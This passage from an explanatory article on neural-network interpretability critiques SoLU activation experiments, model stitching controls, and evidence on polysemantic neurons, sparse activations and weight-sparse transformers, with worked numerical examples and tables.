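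In these controls, each of the two combinations with late SoLU layers had a lower loss than its counterpart with late GELU layers. This complicates the main result, because the asymmetry could come from the late layers instead of the representations fed into them. The losses in the table are invented, but their order is the one Brown and colleagues found.

| Early layers | Late layers | Order of loss | Invented loss |
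|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | SoLU | Lowest | 3.0 |
| GELU | GELU | Second | 3.1 |
| GELU | SoLU | Third | 3.2 |
| SoLU | GELU | Highest | 3.3 |

In this example, switching to the other model's early layers adds 0.2 nats whichever model supplies the late layers. If the early and late layers contribute separately to the loss, the disadvantage of early SoLU layers is

½ · [(L(SoLU→GELU) − L(GELU→SoLU)) − (L(GELU→GELU) − L(SoLU→SoLU))]

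which here is ½ · (0.1 − 0.1), or zero. SoLU's representations would be no worse than GELU's, even though the losses are in the published order. Brown and colleagues plot the losses but do not report this calculation. Their result supports a weakness in SoLU representations only if the gap between the mixed combinations is larger than the gap between the controls.

Late SoLU layers could have an advantage for two reasons. The whole SoLU model might predict text from the Pile better than the GELU model it is paired with. Nobody can rule this out because the pairs' final losses are unpublished. Or late SoLU layers might work better on inputs unlike those in training.

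### Reduced capacity and similar overall loss

Brown and colleagues conjecture that SoLU reduces the capacity of hidden layers. They suggest that GELU representations may contain strictly more information useful for predicting text, and see a possible analogy with the wide and narrow image classifiers.

The analogy is imperfect because the wide classifiers were better networks overall, while GELU and SoLU models of equal size had similar losses in the 2022 experiments. The wide classifiers' early layers also improved the narrow classifiers, but stitching early GELU layers to the SoLU model gave worse results than stitching either model to itself.

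If the asymmetry is real and the two whole models predict equally well, the cause could be a difference in how they organise their computation, without either having less capacity. The GELU model might compute a certain feature in its second layer, and the SoLU model in its third. A stitch after the second layer would then favour the GELU representation, although both models have the feature before they make a prediction. Or the SoLU model might represent the same information in a form that its own late layers can use, but that a linear map cannot convert into one the GELU model can use.

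Stitching can reveal differences that do not appear in the overall loss, but it is weak evidence for a general reduction in capacity. It also cannot show whether features line up with neurons, because the neurons are inside the MLP layers and a linear map between residual streams can undo any rotation of the coordinates.

Another missing control is a stitch between two GELU models trained from different random weights. Stitching a model to itself does not measure the ordinary difference between two training runs, which might account for part of the penalty in the mixed combinations. Bansal and colleagues found that this difference had almost no effect on performance in image classifiers, but they did not test language models.

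Brown and colleagues caution that larger models have qualitatively different features, so the result may not carry over to them. In *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021), stitched image classifiers performed better as the networks got wider, so the penalties in language models this small may be unusually large.

### Doubts about stitching as a measure

Later research has raised doubts about training the map on the task itself, as Brown and colleagues did. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that layers far apart in small image classifiers could be stitched with high accuracy if the sending layer came later in its network than the receiving layer did in its own. They suspected that the map produced a representation that differed from the one the receiving layers normally get but happened to give similar results.

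Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, tested stitching as a measure of similarity on two kinds of image classifier, with ten networks of each. Any reasonable measure of similarity should rate a layer as most similar to itself. Stitching with a map trained on the task did so for only 64 per cent of layers in one kind of network and 24 per cent in the other. The maps often produced vectors unlike those the receiving layers normally got, yet these vectors still led to correct answers.

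The alternative is to fit the map by minimising the distance between its output and the receiving model's own representation, without using the task. With this method, every layer came out as most similar to itself.

If the criticism also applies to language models, a low stitching loss does not show that two representations match. A high loss is better evidence that they differ, because even a map free to produce unusual vectors could not make up the difference. The direction of the asymmetry, however, might depend on which model's late layers respond more usefully to unusual vectors. Repeating the experiment with maps fitted by distance would test this, and would take little computation in models with three or four layers.

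### SoLU in image classifiers

Hollard, Mohimont and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models*, used SoLU to study why some designs for small image classifiers, such as those that run on phones and cameras, lose so much accuracy when they are shrunk below about 1.5 million parameters. They added SoLU to discourage superposition and treated the drop in accuracy as a sign of how much a design depended on superposition.

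These networks hold a vector at each position in an image, and each entry of the vector belongs to a channel. As in a transformer, each block computes an update and adds it to the vector. The blocks combine two operations:

- A pointwise convolution multiplies the vector at each position by a matrix, as W₁ and W₂ do in an MLP layer.
- A depthwise convolution combines neighbouring positions, but treats each channel separately.

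Hollard and colleagues compared three block designs. The inverted bottleneck of MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 increases the number of channels, applies a depthwise convolution, and then reduces the number again. A ConvNeXt-style block applies the depthwise convolution first, then increases and reduces the number of channels. The sandglass block of MobileNeXt applies a depthwise convolution, reduces the number of channels, restores it, and then applies a second depthwise convolution.

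They put all three kinds of block into the same overall network, so that other differences between the original designs would not affect the comparison. Some blocks used LayerNorm and others used BatchNorm, which normalises each channel using its mean and standard deviation over a batch of images. The main test was CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes.

| Block | Width at the depthwise convolution | Normalisation in the block | Reported drop in accuracy with SoLU |
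|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted bottleneck | Enlarged | BatchNorm | Nearly 50% |
| Inverted bottleneck | Enlarged | LayerNorm | 17% |
| Sandglass | Original | BatchNorm | 42% |
| Sandglass | Original | LayerNorm | 4% |
| ConvNeXt-style | Original | BatchNorm | 6% |
| ConvNeXt-style | Original | LayerNorm | 1% |

Hollard and colleagues don't state whether these are percentage points or relative drops. They say their graphs show an "accuracy difference", which suggests points, but they also write that accuracy fell by nearly 50 per cent compared with the baseline, which could mean either. The choice matters little here. If a classifier's accuracy were 90 per cent without SoLU, a 50 per cent drop would leave it at 40 per cent if measured in points, or 45 per cent if relative. For the smaller drops in the table, the two readings would differ by less than 2 points.

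Hollard and colleagues conclude that MobileNetV2, MobileNetV3 and the BatchNorm version of MobileNeXt rely on interference between features, which works badly in very small networks. They recommend keeping the depthwise convolution at the original width and using LayerNorm.

### Where each study placed SoLU

The image experiments extend the 2022 test to a new setting but do not repeat it. In the language models, SoLU replaced GELU inside the MLP layer, so with the extra LayerNorm the vector at each position became

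h + W₂ · LN(SoLU(W₁h + b₁)) + b₂

In the image classifiers, it acted on the output of the whole block F, immediately before the addition:

x + LN(SoLU(F(x)))

None of the three blocks normally has an activation function at this point, so the SoLU was added to the usual activation functions and didn't replace any of them. MobileNetV2's designers had deliberately left the end of the block linear to avoid destroying information in a narrow layer.

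| | Language models, 2022 | Image classifiers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Vector that SoLU acts on | Hidden vector of the MLP layer | Output of the whole block |
| Function that SoLU replaces | GELU | None |
| Step after SoLU and LayerNorm | Multiplication by W₂ | Addition to the residual stream |
| Usual normalisation | LayerNorm | BatchNorm or LayerNorm |
| Task | Predicting the next token | Classifying pictures |
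| Main measure of performance | Loss | Accuracy |

In the MLP layer, W₂ can turn a few strong neurons into any update to the residual stream, with positive and negative entries. A SoLU at the end of the block has no such matrix after it. For example, if a block with four channels computes the update (4, −4, 0, 0), SoLU and an ideal LayerNorm turn it into (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58), before the learned scale and shift. The update (4, 0, 0, 0) gives the same result to two decimal places, so the decrease in the second channel is lost.

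The LayerNorm also gives every update the same length before the learned scale and shift. An ordinary block can change one image's representation a lot and another's hardly at all, which is much harder for a block that ends in LayerNorm. Both restrictions could reduce accuracy even in a network without superposition.

### Superposition or a badly placed activation

Hollard and colleagues give a reason to expect SoLU to harm a network that uses superposition. SoLU's output grows faster than its input, so a channel that responds to two features reacts much too strongly when both are present. In the equivalent function x · exp(x), doubling the input from 1 to 2 makes the output more than five times as large. This would make it harder to determine in later layers which features were present.

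They put SoLU in the residual stream, where Elhage and colleagues argued that the pressure for superposition should be even stronger than in MLP layers, because no activation function acts on the stream's coordinates to give features a reason to line up with them. If the networks depended on superposition in the stream, one would therefore expect a large drop in accuracy.

To look for superposition more directly, Hollard and colleagues compared the activations of pairs of channels on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The results do not match the drops in accuracy. Without SoLU, most channels in both the MobileNetV3 and ConvNeXt-style networks were nearly unrelated, yet adding SoLU lowered accuracy by nearly 50 per cent in MobileNetV3 and by 1 per cent in the ConvNeXt-style network. By the researchers' own definition, nearly unrelated channels indicate only weak superposition, so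 SoLU should have reduced MobileNetV3's accuracy only slightly. In the BatchNorm version of MobileNeXt, more than half of the layers had closely aligned channels, which fits its 42 per cent drop better.

The measure may also miss superposition entirely, because it detects redundancy between channels, and a network can have superposition without redundancy. In the earlier example, three features lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, with two channels as the axes. If each feature appears alone and equally often, the first channel takes the values 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the second takes 0, 0.87 and −0.87. The products of these pairs add up to zero, so the measure gives 0 despite the superposition.

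The effect of normalisation is hard to explain by superposition alone. Switching from BatchNorm to LayerNorm reduced the drop by about two-thirds in the inverted bottleneck and nine-tenths in the sandglass block. Hollard and colleagues infer that BatchNorm amplifies interference, but it might instead make a network with SoLU at the end of each block harder to train. They kept the same training settings throughout and report that other learning rates and optimisers did not change their main findings. This makes a badly chosen learning rate a less likely explanation but does not rule out other training problems.

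The position of the depthwise convolution suggests another, untested explanation. A depthwise convolution at the original width reads each channel of the residual stream separately, so the channels already have distinct roles, and SoLU, which favours single channels, requires little change. The inverted bottleneck first multiplies the stream by a matrix, so its features can lie in any direction, and SoLU would force them into an arrangement that the block does not otherwise need. This explanation fits the drops of 17, 4 and 1 per cent with LayerNorm, but it does not explain the 42 per cent drop for the sandglass block with BatchNorm.

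Hollard and colleagues also designed a new block that followed their recommendations. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, it matched the older MobileNetV1 at very small sizes and did better than MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3. This result supports their design advice more than their explanation for it, because the block also uses a bypass to keep all the channels from its first expansion, which could help for other reasons.

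A badly placed activation therefore explains the drops at least as well as reliance on superposition does. Hollard and colleagues report no results with only the LayerNorm in the new position, or with GELU and a LayerNorm there. If either change caused a similar drop, SoLU's effect on superposition could not be the main cause. A closer repeat of the 2022 test would replace the activation function between the two matrices of the ConvNeXt-style block, which are arranged much like a transformer's MLP layer.

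## Whether sparse activations can produce single-meaning neurons at all

The case for SoLU assumes that neurons in a layer with less superposition will tend to have single meanings. In 2023 Bricken and colleagues reported experiments that cast doubt on this. They trained models in which superposition was impossible, and many neurons still had several meanings.

### One active neuron at a time

*Toy Models of Superposition* proposed two main ways to deal with superposition. One was to extract the features from an ordinary model after training, which Bricken and colleagues eventually did. The other was to train models without superposition, for example by forcing most neurons to stay inactive on any given token. The paper predicted that such models would have a much higher loss, but suggested they would be valuable for research even if they were too inaccurate for practical use.

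Bricken and colleagues tried several ways of making activations sparse and went as far as allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. Superposition cannot occur in such a layer, because it requires several neurons to represent a feature together. But individual neurons still responded to several features, and the researchers gave up on the approach.

In the limiting case, the sparsity that SoLU encourages leaves a single neuron active. With inputs of (10, 5, 5, 5), SoLU gives the strong neuron a value of 9.80 and each weak one 0.03. Doubling the inputs raises the strong value to almost 20 and cuts each weak one to 0.0005. The stricter models also avoid the smuggling problem, because their inactive neurons have no small values for a LayerNorm to enlarge.

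The published account of these experiments is only a few sentences long. It omits the losses, the model sizes, the numbers of neurons and how the researchers kept all but one neuron inactive. It also omits how many neurons they examined and what standard they applied.

These details matter because the mixed neurons could have other causes. If the active neuron could vary in strength, for instance, a weak activation might have represented one feature and a strong one another. Networks that select a single neuron can also be hard to train, because the unselected neurons may receive no training signal. Poor training alone might cause neurons to mix features, and without the losses, one can't tell how well these models had trained.

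### Four features and one neuron

Bricken and colleagues explain their result with a small example. A model has one neuron, which is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally likely features (A, B, C or D) is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. The model must predict that token from the neuron's state.

Suppose first that the neuron fires only on A. When it is on, the model gives token A a probability of 1, and the loss is 0. When it is off, which happens three times out of four, the model can only give B, C and D a probability of a third each, and the loss is ln 3. The average is

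(1/4) · 0 + (3/4) · ln 3 ≈ 0.82

Now suppose that the neuron fires on both A and B. Whether it is on or off, two tokens remain equally likely, so the loss is always

ln 2 ≈ 0.69

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss, although one neuron on its own cannot have superposition.

The reason is that cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, depends on how much information the neuron provides. If the neuron fires in a share q of all cases, the loss in this example is

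ln 4 − H(q), where H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

Without the neuron, the loss would be ln 4, or 1.39. H(q) is the information in the neuron's state, and it is greatest when the neuron is on half the time. A neuron that fires on one of the four features provides 0.56 nats, and one that fires on two provides 0.69. The two features don't need to have anything in common, so pairing A with C or D would work equally well.

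Squared error gives a different answer. Compare the predicted probabilities with a target of 1 for the right token and 0 for the others, and add up the squared differences. If k tokens are equally likely, the total is (k − 1)/k. A neuron that fires only on A then has an average error of

(1/4) · 0 + (3/4) · (2/3) = 0.5

and a neuron that fires on A and B has an error of 1/2 in every case, so the two are tied.

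| Neuron fires on | Cross-entropy (nats) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| A | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| A and B | 0.69 | 0.50 |

Under cross-entropy, the loss from a three-way choice is about 1.6 times the loss from a two-way choice, which outweighs the benefit of predicting A perfectly. Under squared error, the ratio is only 1.33, and the two effects cancel. If errors in the probability of token A counted double, the neuron that fires only on A would have the lower loss, at 0.5 compared with 0.625.

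This exception does not apply to SoLU, because language models do not train on squared error. Sparse autoencoders learn to rebuild a model's activations from a few features at a time, usually by minimizing squared error, so Bricken and colleagues think sparsity can work in them even though it failed in the language model itself.

### Assumptions behind the example

The most important assumption is that the model has too few neurons. Suppose a layer has eight equally common features and four neurons, and exactly one neuron is active at a time. If each neuron represents two features, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If three neurons represent one feature each and the fourth represents the other five, the loss is (5/8) · ln 5, or 1.01. With eight neurons, every feature could have its own neuron and the loss would be 0, so mixing features would only make predictions worse.

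Real language models probably also have fewer neurons than features. Bricken and colleagues extracted up to 131,072 features from a layer of 512 neurons, and kept finding rarer ones as they extracted more. Some of these may not be distinct features of the model, but a layer with a neuron for each would have to be much wider than usual.

The example also assumes that the four features are equally common. If A were present half the time and the others a sixth of the time each, a neuron that fired only on A would give a loss of 0.55, compared with 0.61 for one that fired on A and B. Common features can therefore get their own neurons even under cross-entropy. But most features of text are rare, and a neuron that fires on only one of them provides very little information.

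In a real transformer, attention layers and other MLP layers can also help to distinguish A from B, which changes what a neuron needs to represent. The features that share a neuron may be related. If A and B were two kinds of number, "A or B" would be a broader category that a person could easily understand. The example explains why neurons may combine features, but only the experiments suggest that the combinations are hard to interpret.

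### Toy models trained on squared error

Two earlier studies found single-meaning neurons or features represented separately, but both used squared error as the loss. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained small networks to recover 512 artificial features from 64 numbers. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss with very different numbers of single-meaning neurons, depending on the learning rate. In the network trained at the highest rate, 503 features had exactly one such neuron and five had two. Starting the neurons with negative biases, which made them hard to activate at first, reliably produced similar networks.

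The method worked for ReLU and, with some changes, for GELU. Jermyn and colleagues also tried SoLU, but it behaved so differently that they stopped without clear results. The main finding may not apply to language models. Bricken and colleagues, including Jermyn and Schiefer, wrote that later work on more realistic tasks suggested the equal losses were specific to the original task.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, derived when features should share dimensions in a simple network. The most important features each get their own dimension, less important ones share, and the network doesn't represent the least important. With six features and three neurons, a feature at least 2.5 times as important as each of the others gets its own dimension, however sparse the features are. But the network adds up the squares of its neurons' inputs,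 and rotating the coordinates doesn't change this sum. A feature with its own dimension may therefore still be spread over several neurons.

### What a better activation function could achieve

An activation function affects how easily a network can spread a feature over several neurons, but it does not change the loss that the network trains on. If Bricken and colleagues are right, a better version of SoLU could remove superposition entirely and still leave many neurons with several meanings. They also doubt that any architectural change can produce a language model in which every neuron has one meaning.

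This may be too pessimistic, since the evidence consists of unpublished experiments and an example that depends on a shortage of neurons. A much wider layer might work if someone found an affordable way to train it. But there are other obstacles. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a network can multiply two numbers using

xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4

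Some neurons would then respond to x + y and others to x − y. Every neuron would respond to both features, even though there are only two and the network needs no superposition to represent them. The post also cites a January 2024 Anthropic update, according to which forcing a one-layer transformer to have sparse activations could lead it to represent features non-linearly. This would make the features harder to find as directions.

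SoLU could still bring a partial gain by giving common features their own neurons while rarer features continued to share. The proportion of interpretable neurons would then rise without reaching 100 per cent. The 2022 ratings are consistent with this, since about 40 per cent of neurons failed even in the smaller SoLU models, on a test that the researchers later considered too lenient. Some of the neurons that failed may have had a single meaning that was hard to spot.

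Bricken and colleagues suspect that SoLU makes some neurons easier to understand and others harder. That would suit someone studying how a model detects base64 text, who needs only a few clear neurons, but not someone trying to show that a model lacks a harmful mechanism.

### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

Recent research suggests that neurons in ordinary models may be more useful than many researchers had assumed. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with gated activations. A circuit here is a small set of components that accounts for a particular behaviour. Their main test was subject–verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents".

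They ranked the neurons by their estimated effect on this choice and kept only the highest-ranked, setting all the others to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Setting only those neurons to their averages removed almost all of the behaviour. Circuits made of features from sparse autoencoders were no smaller for the same accuracy.

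Arora and colleagues got different results from earlier work because they changed the method in two ways. Other researchers had usually examined the output of the MLP layer, after the second matrix, where single coordinates have no special meaning. Arora and colleagues examined the neurons themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also estimated each neuron's effect with a better method.

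The experiments measured how many neurons a behaviour requires, not how many meanings each neuron has. A neuron that helps with plural subjects could also fire on computer code or Korean text and still belong to the circuit, because the test sentences contain neither. The result is therefore compatible with the polysemantic neurons Bricken and colleagues found. The experiments also did not test SoLU, because all the models had ordinary activation functions.

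If a few hundred ordinary neurons can account for a behaviour, one argument for SoLU is weaker, because researchers may not need a special activation function to find which parts of a model are involved. They would still have to explain what those neurons do, which would be easier if each neuron had a single meaning.

### Neurons that specialise without SoLU

In *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (August 2026), Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues come closer to measuring whether neurons have single meanings. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons to predict a number from 60 inputs. The artificial data fell into 25 clusters, and a different input determined the answer in each cluster.

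The researchers called a neuron specialised if its weights pointed almost entirely along the two directions that mattered for one cluster. They then measured how much of the neuron's squared activation came from that cluster. The table gives averages over three training runs and leaves out neurons that contributed almost nothing to the prediction. Its last column is the product of the two before it.

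| Activation function | Active neurons | Specialised, share of active | More than half of activation from own cluster, share of specialised | Both, share of active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16% | 66% | 10% |
| GELU | 431 | 78% | 46% | 36% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 406 | 44% | 96% | 42% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 249 | 58% | 72% | 41% |

Neurons can specialise under standard activation functions, without a softmax to encourage it. The gated functions did best on the combined measure, but nobody knows how SoLU would compare with them in a language model.

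However, the conditions favoured single-meaning neurons. The networks had far more neurons than clusters, and they were trained on squared error, the type of loss for which Bricken and colleagues make an exception. The standard was also fairly lenient, since a neuron passed if just over half of its squared activation came from one cluster. Abedsoltan and colleagues did not test SoLU or text. Their results show that ordinary networks with enough neurons can form single-meaning ones, but the conditions in a language model are very different.

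### The cost of weight-sparse transformers

If sparse activations are not enough, another option is to restrict the connections between neurons. In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights are exactly zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained models like this on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). In the sparsest ones, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

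Limiting the number of connections in a model creates pressure against mixing features in one neuron, because each extra feature that a neuron detects may require more connections. Sparse activations do not create this pressure, and SoLU leaves every connection available.

Gao and colleagues removed as much of each model as they could while it still performed well on 20 simple coding tasks. The circuits that remained in the weight-sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. One circuit, which determines whether a string closes with a single or double quotation mark, had 12 components and 9 connections.

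Gao and colleagues estimate that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability, a much larger penalty than SoLU's. This is partly because an Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations a second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion outside the circuits built for such blocks. Gao and colleagues think better methods could narrow the gap, but that weight-sparse models will probably never be as efficient as ordinary ones.

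| Change to the model | Cost of matching an ordinary model | Measured benefit |
|---|---|---|
| SoLU with LayerNorm | At most about 5% more parameters; training under 1% slower | Interpretable neurons up from about 35% to 60%, less in the largest model |
| Bare SoLU | 1.4 to 2 times the parameters | No published ratings |
| Weight sparsity | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Circuits about 16 times smaller |

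The penalties are measured in different units, but the gap between them is so wide that this hardly matters. The benefits are harder to compare because one is a small circuit and the other is a neuron with a clear meaning.

Weight sparsity did not produce only single-meaning neurons either. In the quotation-mark circuit, some components had exactly one meaning across all the training text and others did not. In circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several components that also had other functions, though much less than in ordinary models. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most parts of the network. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between loss and circuit size. Bricken and colleagues used a different measure, but this result also suggests that making activations sparser eventually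 stops helping.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights instead of neurons. They set one weight to zero, found the text on which the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule for when the weight matters. On new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to undo most of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else had to undo very little. The second condition guards against overly broad rules, which the SoLU ratings could not do.

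About 15 per cent of the non-zero weights sampled from one of OpenAI's models passed reliably. In a separate pair of models with the same architecture, 9.6 per cent passed in the weight-sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the ordinary one. The relative improvement is large, but most of the remaining weights still had no short explanation that held up.
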